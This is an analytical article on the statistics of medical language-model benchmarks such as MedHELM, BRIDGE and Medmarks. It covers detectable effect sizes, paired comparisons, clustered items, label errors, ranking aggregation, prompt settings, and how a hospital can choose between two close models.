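A benchmark's builders can estimate before a comparison how small a gap it could reveal. The minimum detectable effect (MDE) is the true gap that a test would find significant 80% of the time:

MDE = (1.96 + 0.84) · σ / √n

Here σ is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between the two models. The 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and the 0.84 adds enough margin for the test to reach that threshold four times in five. In the worked example, 60 disagreements give a σ of 0.244 and an MDE of 2.2 points, while 200 disagreements give a σ of 0.447 and an MDE of 4.0 points.

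A's 2-point lead was significant with 60 disagreements, although it is below the MDE of 2.2 points, because an observed gap only has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, or 1.5 points, to be significant. The MDE is a planning figure. If A's true lead is 2 points, the test would detect it about 74% of the time at the lower rate of disagreement and 29% of the time at the higher one. Detecting it 80% of the time at the higher rate would take about 3,900 questions.

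Small tests also exaggerate the gaps they detect. On a 1,000-question test with 200 disagreements, a lead has to reach 2.8 points to be significant. If model A's true lead is 2 points, every significant result in its favour will overstate that lead.

Miller cites Card and colleagues' 2020 paper on statistical power, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, and calculates that detecting a 3-point gap between two models takes about 969 questions under plausible assumptions. He suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions. Eighteen of MedHELM's 37 benchmarks have at least 1,000.

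### What MedHELM's power analysis supports

MedHELM's developers calculated the MDE for every pair of models on each benchmark and averaged the results. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) list the averages for 35 benchmarks in the preprint version of the MedHELM paper. These are some of them, in points on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Benchmark | Items | Scoring | MDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaceBias | 167 | Right or wrong | 9.2 |
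| N2C2-CT (trial eligibility) | 86 | Right or wrong | 8.7 |
| CLEAR | 1,022 | Right or wrong | 5.4 |
| ClinicReferral | 326 | Right or wrong | 5.0 |
| HeadQA (exam questions) | 1,000 | Right or wrong | 3.0 |
| MentalHealth | 67 | Jury | 3.2 |
| MIMIC-BHC (hospital course) | 1,000 | Jury | 1.9 |
| MedDialog | 1,000 | Jury | 0.7 |

On the benchmarks with about 1,000 right-or-wrong items, the MDE runs from 3.0 to 5.4 points, so a true 2-point gap would usually go undetected on any one of them. The MDE for CLEAR implies that a typical pair of models disagreed on about 38% of items, far more than in either version of the worked example.

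The jury benchmarks have smaller MDEs because the jury gives most outputs similar ratings, so the differences between models vary little from item to item. That makes the average rating precise, but a consistent bias in the judges would remain no matter how many items they graded.

*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* states that its power analysis confirmed that the differences between models are "statistically meaningful rather than due to random variation". A minimum detectable effect (MDE) can't confirm this unless someone compares it with the observed gap, which isn't part of its formula. The caption to the paper's chart of scores more accurately says that statistical significance "varies by benchmark".

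On ClinicReferral, which tests whether models can tell if a patient qualifies for a particular clinic, seven of the nine models scored between 0.89 and 0.91. The largest gap among them is about 2 points, below the MDE of 5. Llama 3.3 scored 0.78, at least 11 points below those seven, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be luck. The benchmark therefore separates Llama from the seven but gives no good reason to rank them against each other.

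### Narrow gaps in BRIDGE

Wu and colleagues report a 95% interval for each model's overall score and p-values for some comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash leads the zero-shot ranking with 44.8 (44.1 to 45.6), followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 44.2 (43.5 to 45.0) and GPT-4o with 44.2 (43.4 to 45.0). All three intervals overlap from 44.1 to 45.0.

Two models can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, though many readers assume otherwise. In the worked example, A's and B's intervals extend about 2.5 points each way, so they would overlap until the gap reached about 5 points, but a gap of 3.6 points would already be significant with separate samples. Overlap is even less informative when the models have answered the same items. A's and B's intervals are the same whether the models disagree on 60 questions or 200, but the difference is significant in only one of those cases.

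A small gap between two models is more informative when their intervals don't overlap. With five examples in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 55.5 (54.7 to 56.3) and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 53.4 (52.6 to 54.2), so sampling error probably doesn't explain that gap.

The paper's methods section describes a bootstrap with 1,000 resamples and a "two-sided significance test". It doesn't specify what the bootstrap resamples or whether the test pairs the models, but the published numbers are strong evidence about both.

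The bootstrap almost certainly drew items within each task, not whole tasks. Drawing whole tasks would give an interval of ±0.8 points only if the 87 task scores had a standard deviation of about 4 points. The true figure must be far higher, because the best scores by type of task range from 9.9 for coding to 87.6 for inference. The intervals therefore show how much a model's score might change with other items from the same 87 tasks, but not with other tasks.

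The p-values can be checked in a similar way. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published intervals, the first by treating the models as separate samples and the second by assuming a correlation of 0.5 between their scores.

| Comparison | Scores | Published p | p, separate samples | p, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 | 44.8, 44.2 | – | 0.27 | 0.12 |
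| MedGemma 27B and Gemma 3 27B | 40.8, 39.9 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B | 39.9, 39.1 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

The published p-values are almost exactly what an unpaired test would give. If Wu and colleagues used one, they probably understated the evidence for these two gaps. The two Llama models are the same size and from the same family, so their scores may well have a correlation above 0.5, and the newer version's small lead could be real. Calculating the true correlation would require the item-level results. The same problem will affect any close pair on the leaderboard.

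### Repeated answers and related questions

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, because it normally generates its words partly at random. An interval from a single run already includes this randomness, as long as it affects each question separately. Asking each question several times and averaging the answers makes the interval narrower. In an example by Miller, where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each one twice lowers the variance of the score by a third, and asking four times lowers it by half. Repeats can remove at most two thirds of the variance in this example, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

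Sampling more answers per question helps most when the benchmark is small. For a benchmark of 198 questions, Miller calculates that going from one answer to ten would lower the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

Both medical suites instead turn the randomness off for most or all models by setting the temperature parameter to zero. This makes a run easier to reproduce but not more precise. A model that would choose the right answer to a true-or-false question 60% of the time now chooses it every time, and one that would choose it 40% of the time never does. In Miller's example, the resulting variance is the same as for a single run with the randomness on, and repeating the run no longer reduces it. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score, so Miller advises against doing it just to reduce noise.

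The usual interval doesn't account for chance effects that touch many items at once. Wu and colleagues drew five worked examples for each dataset only once, with a fixed random seed. A different five might have helped one model and hurt another across the whole task, and the intervals for the few-shot scores don't include that variation.

Related questions cause a bigger problem. The formulas assume that every item is an independent draw, but a benchmark may ask ten questions about each patient. If a model misreads the patient's record, it may get several of the ten wrong for the same reason. With m questions per patient and a correlation of ρ between the results for the same patient, the variance is larger by a factor of about

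1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose the 1,000 questions in the worked example come from 100 patients, with ten questions each. If the differences between A and B are correlated at only 0.1 within a patient, the variance nearly doubles. The p-value for the case with 60 disagreements then rises from 0.01 to 0.06, or to 0.18 if the correlation is 0.3.

Miller measured this effect with Anthropic's models on general benchmarks. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and its standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points after allowing for the shared passages. On MGSM, which has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled. On RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, it rose by only 10%.

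BRIDGE has both kinds of overlap. Its 87 tasks come from 59 sources, and several tasks, including those on diabetes and hypertension, use the same set of n2c2 notes. MedNLI and its Russian translation contain the same sentence pairs. MedHELM's MDE formula also treats every item as independent. Resampling whole patients in the bootstrap, with all their questions, corrects for this, as does using a standard error that accounts for the groups.

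### Many models at once

At a significance threshold of 0.05, one in 20 comparisons between equally good models gives a false alarm. That is tolerable for a single comparison. But according to Mass General Brigham's *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care*, the BRIDGE leaderboard now has 107 models, which makes 5,671 possible pairs. If all 107 were equally good, about 280 pairs would still show a statistically significant difference.

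The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. Nine models make 36 pairs, so each pair would need a p-value below 0.0014. A's lead over B, with a p-value of 0.01, would fail this test if A and B had been picked from the nine models because their gap was the most striking. The correction is strict, and researchers who can accept a few false alarms often use milder ones that limit the share of findings that are false.

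Picking the top model from a list also inflates its score. Suppose nine models all have a true accuracy of 80% and their errors on 1,000 questions are unrelated. The highest score will average about 81.9% by chance alone. The effect is smaller when the models miss many of the same questions, but the winner's score will still tend to fall on a new test.

A hospital usually asks a narrower question, such as whether a new model is better than the one it already uses. If it chooses the two models and the benchmark before looking at any results, it is making one comparison and needs no correction for multiple comparisons. If it first uses a leaderboard to find a promising model, it should confirm the result on notes that were not used to choose the model.

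### Wrong labels

None of these intervals accounts for mistakes in the reference answers. If 5% of the labels on a yes-or-no benchmark are wrong at random, a true gap of 2 points shrinks only to 1.8. Mistakes that favour one model are a more serious problem.

When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them matches the label, so correcting a wrong label takes a point from one model and gives it to the other. In the case with 60 disagreements, A wins 40 to 20. If ten of A's 40 wins came from wrong labels, correcting those ten labels, which make up 1% of the benchmark, would produce a 30–30 tie.

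Published error rates for medical references are rough, but many are higher than 1%. Bedi and colleagues used a small model, GPT-4o mini, rather than a clinician to look for references that relied on information missing from the input. It flagged fewer than 5% of references in three of the five benchmarks they had built from existing data, and more in the other two. Gao and colleagues' screen for miscounted days flagged 6.3% of their heart surgery references. Wu and colleagues didn't recheck BRIDGE's labels, so its error rate is unknown.

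Checking all 1,000 labels by hand would be expensive, but the gap between two models on yes-or-no questions depends only on the items where they disagree. If both models gave the same answer, correcting the label changes both scores equally. Clinicians would therefore need to review only 60 items in one case and 200 in the other. They should do this without knowing which model gave which answer.

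### Whether the gap matters to patients

Whether a gap between two models matters depends on the consequences of their mistakes. Statistical significance doesn't measure those consequences, and it depends heavily on the number of questions. A gap of a tenth of a point will be significant if the test has enough questions, while a test with too few will fail to show that a dangerous difference is significant.

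Suppose two models screen scan reports for an urgent finding that occurs in 2% of them. One model misses it in 0.1% of all reports and the other in 0.3%, and they raise equally few false alarms. Their accuracies differ by only 0.2 percentage points, but a hospital group that handles 500,000 reports a year would miss 1,000 more urgent findings with the worse model.

If the models never miss the same report, detecting that gap would take about 7,800 randomly chosen reports, more than seven times as many as MedHELM's largest benchmark has. But only the 2% of reports with the finding provide evidence about misses. One model misses 5% of those and the other misses 15%, so a test set of about 150 such reports would usually be enough to reveal the difference. The hospital would need a separate set of reports without the finding to measure false alarms.

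Large gaps can be unimportant. In Tangchitnob and colleagues' study, MedGemma led Qwen 3 by 9 points, but the lead depended on exact borders, so it is no reason to choose MedGemma for counting patients with a given condition.

Speed can also matter more than a narrow lead in accuracy. In *ClinBench*, LLaMA3.1-70b beat GPT-4o-mini by only 0.01 in mean F1 but took 42.7 minutes on average, compared with 13.4. Even if that lead were statistically certain, many hospitals would prefer the faster model.

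It helps to decide in advance how large a gap would change the choice. If a hospital would switch from B to A only for an improvement of at least 5 points, the interval of −0.8 to 4.8 is a fairly clear reason to stay with B. The test didn't establish that A is better, but it did make a 5-point improvement unlikely, which the hospital could not have learned from the p-value of 0.16 alone.

The questions on which the models disagree are also worth reading. The 40 that only A got right might involve labelling old, minor conditions, while the 20 that only B got right involve drug allergies that B identified and A missed. A would still have the higher accuracy, with a p-value of 0.01, but a hospital that wanted a model to check prescriptions should choose B.

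## How many benchmarks become one ranking

Few people choosing a model will read 37 results, so leaderboards combine them into one number, usually a macro-average or a win rate. A macro-average is the plain mean of a model's scores across all benchmarks. A win rate is the share of comparisons the model wins, where each comparison is with one rival on one benchmark.

### Nine models, two rankings

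*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* gives both numbers for its nine models.

| Model | Win rate | Macro-average |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| o3-mini | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.30 | 0.70 |
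| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.23 | 0.68 |

The macro-averages range only from 0.68 to 0.77, while the win rates range from 0.23 to 0.66. Win rates vary more because a win counts the same no matter how small the margin. A model that beat every rival by 0.001 on every benchmark would have a win rate of 1.

A tie counts as a win for both models under the paper's definition. Frequent ties would push the average win rate above 0.5, but the nine published rates average 0.499, so exact ties must have been rare and the rule had little effect.

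The two methods can name different winners. Suppose models X and Y take three benchmarks:

| | Labelling notes | Answering questions | Assigning codes | Macro-average | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Y | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.33 |

X scores 0.02 higher than Y on two benchmarks, and Y scores 0.20 higher on the third. A hospital that needs billing codes should clearly prefer Y, and one that only labels notes has a slight reason to prefer X.

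Macro-average and win rate rank GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in opposite orders. GPT-4o has the higher macro-average (0.74 to 0.73), but Claude has the higher win rate (0.63 to 0.58). In the paper's chart of individual scores, which gives two decimals, Claude is ahead on 19 benchmarks, GPT-4o is ahead on 13, and they are level on five. Claude's average winning margin is 0.05 and GPT-4o's is 0.08. Almost half of GPT-4o's combined winning margin comes from two benchmarks: EHRSQL, where the model writes database queries (0.32 to 0.08), and RaceBias, where it looks for racially biased answers (0.90 to 0.66). Without EHRSQL, Claude would have the higher macro-average.

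Rounding also makes the gap between the macro-averages look larger than it is. The scores in the chart average about 0.737 for GPT-4o, which rounds up, and 0.735 for Claude, which rounds down.

### What each method rewards

Benchmarks on which the models' scores vary widely have the most influence on a macro-average. On one of MedHELM's benchmarks for clinical decisions, GPT-4o mini scored 0.91 and DeepSeek R1 scored 0.22. That result alone changes the difference between their macro-averages by 0.019, about a fifth of the distance between first and last place. The benchmark appears to be EHRSHOT, which tests how well models predict what will happen to patients. A model that nearly always answered "no" might do well on it. The jury's ratings vary much less between models, so the writing benchmarks have less influence than their number suggests.

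A win rate avoids this problem, but it depends on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose the comparison also includes two weaker models that each score 0.70, 0.70 and 0.50. X beats each of them on two benchmarks, and Y beats each of them on all three. X now has six wins out of nine and Y has seven, so Y takes the lead although neither model's scores have changed. Adding several versions of one model to a real leaderboard can have the same effect.

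The same problem weakens one of the MedHELM paper's conclusions. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from the 86th percentile on general leaderboards to the 44th on MedHELM, and GPT-4o fell from the 80th to the 56th. The researchers took this as proof that general benchmarks can't reliably predict medical ability. But the 44th and 56th percentiles are sixth and fifth place out of nine. A good model can easily rank above most of a large, mixed field and still come sixth among nine strong models.

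Both methods give every benchmark equal weight, so MedHELM's 67 mental health conversations count as much as 1,000 exam questions. Clinical decision support, with 12 benchmarks, also counts for more than administration, with five. Averaging the five category scores instead changes the macro-average order only by swapping GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were nearly level.

### Accuracy, F1 and ROUGE in one average

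Wu and colleagues calculate BRIDGE's overall score by averaging the main metric of each of its 87 tasks, whether that is accuracy, F1 or ROUGE. They acknowledge that mixing metrics may make the score inconsistent. Their leaderboard also shows results for each type of task.

The leaderboard's individual scores show what makes up DeepSeek-R1's score of 44.2. This table lists the tasks in the order Wu and colleagues use there.

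| Kind of task | Main metric | Tasks | Mean score | Contribution to the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing labels for a text | Mostly accuracy | 35 | 59.5 | 23.9 |
| Extracting entities, events and codes | F1 | 42 | 36.1 | 17.4 |
| Writing answers and summaries | ROUGE | 10 | 24.9 | 2.9 |

This average gives equal weight to a point of accuracy, a point of F1 and a point of ROUGE, although they measure different things. It also hides large differences between tasks. DeepSeek-R1 scored above 90 on six tasks and below 2 on three others, all of them coding tasks.

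Wu and colleagues contrast the 44.2 with the model's 92 on US medical licensing questions and call the discrepancy "sobering". (They also describe 44.2 as the highest score of any model they tested, but their results table gives Gemini 2.5 Flash 44.8.) 100 would have to be a realistic score on both tests for the contrast to mean that the model does well on textbook questions but fails at half of its clinical work.

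Even an excellent clinician would not be expected to score 100 on BRIDGE. A clinician who chose every label correctly, agreed with the annotators' entities at an F1 of 80, and wrote summaries that scored 25 on ROUGE would score 82 overall. A low ROUGE score is plausible because even good summaries share few words with their references. The human score could well be lower than 82, because some of the labels record how long a patient stayed in hospital or whether the patient died, which nobody can reliably predict from the notes.

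Much of the remaining gap is probably real, especially in coding, but some of it comes from unfamiliar conventions. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 44.2 to 51.4 when the prompt included five worked examples, which can't have taught it much medicine. The comparison with exam scores is good evidence that they are a poor guide to performance on these tasks, but it doesn't show that the model is half as good at clinical work as it is at exams.

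One odd task can also change the ranking. Gemma 4 31B, a small open model from Google, scored 87.1 on predicting deaths in hospital from MIMIC-III notes, while GPT-4o scored 70.7, DeepSeek-R1 37.8 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 32.9. Most hospital patients survive, so a program that always predicted survival would probably score much higher than DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If DeepSeek-R1 had matched Gemma on this task alone, its overall score would have risen by almost 0.6 points, enough to tie with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

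### Five examples in the prompt

A leaderboard lists models by name, but each score comes from running a model with a particular prompt and settings, and changing these can affect the score more than changing the model.

In the BRIDGE paper, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked fifth with a score of 43.8 when given no examples, and first with 55.5 when given five examples per task. This 11.7-point gain is larger than the gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranked first without examples, and Llama 4 Scout, which scored 35.1 without them. Even MedGemma 27B scored 52.0 with examples, well above the best score of any model without them.

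Including examples in the prompt raised the scores of 91 of the 95 models, but by very different amounts. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B, a small medical model, rose from 14.2 to 33.1. DeepSeek-R1 gained 7.2 points but still fell from second place to outside the top five. Wu and colleagues suggest that examples help some medical models most because developers trained them on too narrow a range of instructions. The few-shot ranking is therefore relevant to a hospital only if it plans to put examples in its prompts.

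A version of Gemini 1.5 Pro came last in MedHELM, below Llama 3.3 70B. On BRIDGE, another version beat Llama by about 4 points even without examples in the prompt, so examples can't fully explain the difference in ranking. The two teams also tested different snapshots of Gemini (001 in MedHELM and 002 in BRIDGE) and used different tasks, languages and scoring rules. The published results don't show how much each of these contributed.

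Clinicians' preferences produce a third ranking. In Stanford HAI's *MedArena* (2025), clinicians ask their own questions and vote for the better of two answers. By April 2025, more than 300 clinicians had cast over 1,200 votes, and they preferred Gemini models to GPT-4o by a significant margin. MedHELM, however, ranks GPT-4o above both Gemini models it tested.

### Wording, order and format

MedHELM gives every model the same prompt, but any single wording may suit one model better than another. The eCream Project's *ECREAM-LLM Leaderboard*, which covers clinical tasks in six languages, reduces this risk by running every task with several prompts.

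In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested how the order of answer options affects models' scores on multiple-choice questions. Medmarks is a suite of 30 public benchmarks from the medical AI company Sophont and its research community. The team ran most of the multiple-choice benchmarks once with the options in their original order and twice with them shuffled. On M-ARC, a small set of reasoning questions, Grok 4's best and worst scores differed by 0.11. When the team repeated the questions without shuffling, the spread was only 0.02, so most of the variation came from the shuffling. The effect was smaller for GPT-5.1, whose spread was 0.05 with shuffling and 0.03 without.

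The team also found that its first scoring script marked correct answers wrong because of their format. Small and medically trained models were the most likely to ignore the instructions, but even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph where the prompt required a short answer. The team then wrote a script that accepts the letter of the right option, its text, or both.

### Reasoning effort and output limits

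Forcing models to reason step by step helped only 11 of the 95 models in BRIDGE. It lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 44.8 to 43.3 and DeepSeek-R1's from 44.2 to 42.1. Wu and colleagues attribute this to gaps in medical knowledge and a higher risk of invented facts. Longer replies may also have led to more formatting errors.

The result doesn't mean that reasoning is useless, because DeepSeek-R1 already reasons before it answers, with or without the instruction. Warner and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning more directly, using a setting in OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. A higher setting improved scores on all but two benchmarks, one of which was PubMedQA. Training a model to reason usually helped as well, but the reasoning versions of Mistral's Ministral models did worse than the ordinary ones.

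The choice of default reasoning effort affects the ranking. Warner and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Pro Preview at high effort, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 at medium effort, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with no extended reasoning. On the 19 benchmarks with checkable answers, Gemini's win rate was 0.663 and Claude's was 0.626. Turning on Claude's reasoning might have closed that gap, at a higher price.

A model that reasons at length also needs a high token limit, because if it runs out of tokens while reasoning, it usually leaves no answer to score. Warner and colleagues allowed about 32,000 tokens per reply, and Mirothinker 1.5 30B still reached the limit on 13% of its attempts. Other setups have far lower limits, such as the one-token limit for a sample yes-or-no benchmark in *MedHELM*, the online documentation from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). One token is enough for a model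 that answers immediately, but a model whose reasoning counts towards the limit would run out before answering.

Hospitals that run open models on their own hardware often compress them to save memory, which creates another version of each model. In Warner and colleagues' tests of Qwen3 30B, storing each of the model's numbers in 8 bits caused almost no loss in performance, while using 4 bits caused a small but consistent loss.

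### Where the leaderboards stand in late 2026

The latest available standings for MedHELM, BRIDGE and Medmarks omit Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, which are among the strongest public models. The table also includes MedSafe-Dx, a newer and much narrower leaderboard.

| Leaderboard | Standings from | Models | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedHELM | 5 February 2026 | – | GPT-5, win rate 0.703 |
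| BRIDGE, no examples | 8 April 2026 | 107 | Gemma 4 31B, 46.7 |
| Medmarks, checkable answers | May 2026 | 61 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, win rate 0.663 |
| Medmarks, open-ended answers | May 2026 | 12 | GPT-5.2, win rate 0.639 |
| MedSafe-Dx | November 2026 | 20 | Claude Opus 5.5, 73.5 |

The MedHELM figure of 0.703 for GPT-5 comes from Good Judgment Open (2026), a forecasting site that asked its users which model would lead in May. OpenAI's o4-mini was a close second with 0.697. Neither model was among the nine in the MedHELM paper, and GPT-5's score can't be compared with DeepSeek R1's 0.66 in that paper, because each win rate depends on the other models included at the time.

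BRIDGE's leaderboard had no newer update at the end of July. It includes no proprietary models newer than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so Gemma 4 31B's first place doesn't show that it is close to the frontier. Some models are missing because Wu and colleagues can send patient records only to models running on systems that comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. They also left out several newer models for lack of access or resources.

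Wu, Xie and Gu's *BRIDGE-OPEN Leaderboard* ranks the same models using only the tasks whose data anyone can download. Gemma's lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash shrinks there from 1.9 points to 0.4. The smaller Gemma 4 26B drops from third place to fifth, behind DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. The open version leaves out the task on predicting deaths, among others.

Medmarks covers more recent models. Sophont's *Medmarks v0.1, a new LLM benchmark suite of medical tasks* introduced it as a live leaderboard with 20 benchmarks and 46 models. By May 2026 it had 30 benchmarks and 61 models in 71 configurations. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on benchmarks with checkable answers but eighth of 12 on open-ended ones, while GPT-5.2 went from fifth to first. GPT-5 mini is one of the two judges on nearly all of the open-ended benchmarks, so bias toward its own model family could have helped GPT-5.2. That bias probably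 doesn't explain all of the difference between the rankings, since Baichuan M3, a Chinese medical model, came third on the open-ended benchmarks.

The Medmarks win rates are not fully consistent. Warner and colleagues conclude that medical training improves general models, citing AntAngelMed, a medical version of Ling Flash 2.0, as one example. Their text gives the two models win rates of 0.552 and 0.517, but one of their tables gives 0.489 and 0.487. The benefit of the medical training is either 0.035 or 0.002, depending on which pair is right.

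MedSafe-Dx has the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, but it tests a single decision. Each model reads a summary of a synthetic patient and decides whether the patient needs prompt attention. A perfect score is 100, and a program that flagged everyone for a possible heart attack would score 0. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* reports no clear leader, because Claude Opus 5.5's score of 73.5 isn't statistically distinguishable from those of four other models.

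Cortico, which makes clinical software, discloses that some of the models it ranks helped build the test. Claude Opus 5.5 helped code the rules, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra wrote the literature reference behind them. If these models made mistakes that ended up in the answer key, they would get credit for repeating them.

### Choosing between two close models

Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft the brief hospital course in its discharge notes, and two models are close on every leaderboard. The overall rankings are useful for narrowing a hundred models to two, but not for choosing between those two. Even BRIDGE's task on this kind of summary is little help. The leading models' ROUGE scores on it range from about 13 to 20, and Qwen2.5 72B, a model from 2024, scores higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1.

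The hospital can test both models on its own notes by following CRFM's instructions for the program behind MedHELM. The hospital's data team prepares three files: a prompt with gaps for each patient's details, a table of notes with any reference answers, and a settings file that specifies the output limit and the metrics. The available metrics are exact match, ROUGE, BERTScore and a jury of models. A trial run on ten items takes about 15 minutes once the software is installed.

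The jury can run on the hospital's own computers, so the notes don't have to leave the building. CRFM's sample setup uses a single judge, Qwen2.5 7B, which is a small, old model, so a hospital would want clinicians to check a sample of its ratings. The program ignores any rating that isn't in the right format. If a judge gets the format wrong more often on long or difficult summaries, the average will give too much weight to the easier ones, so the team should count the missing ratings for each model.

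To compare the models fairly, the hospital should put equal effort into a prompt for each one, developing the prompts on notes that it leaves out of the test. MedHELM's rule of one prompt for every model makes sense for a public ranking, but a hospital will use only one model and can adapt the prompt to it. The test should use the exact model version, reasoning effort and output limit that the hospital intends to use, and should include long and untidy notes. Clinicians can read the two summaries of each stay without knowing which model wrote which, and count the errors that could affect care.

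If the two models make about equally many serious errors, cost may decide between them, but published benchmark costs are a poor guide to running costs. MedHELM's upper estimates for testing a model range from $805 for GPT-4o mini to $1,850 for DeepSeek R1, a ratio of 2.3. Those totals include the jury, which a hospital wouldn't pay to grade every note. Without the jury, the cost is $39 for GPT-4o mini and at least $890 for DeepSeek R1, a ratio of more than 20.

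Open models aren't always cheaper. Warner and colleagues estimated the cost of running them at $2 per hour per graphics processor. GLM 4.7, the best open model on their checkable benchmarks, generated more than five times as many tokens as GPT-5.2 and cost more per question than the cheapest frontier models. A hospital might still choose it to keep patient data in-house.

A large difference in price can also be small compared with the cost of staff time. On MedSafe-Dx, GPT-6 Luna's 900 answers cost $0.46 and GPT-6 Astra's cost $21.97, and Cortico could not distinguish their scores. At those prices, 500,000 notes a year would cost about $260 with Luna and $12,200 with Astra, a difference of 2.4 cents per note. If a doctor's time costs $2 a minute, Astra would pay for itself by saving one minute of corrections in every 84 notes. A test on 900 synthetic patients can't show whether Astra would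 save that much time, but the hospital could find out by timing its doctors as they correct drafts from both models.
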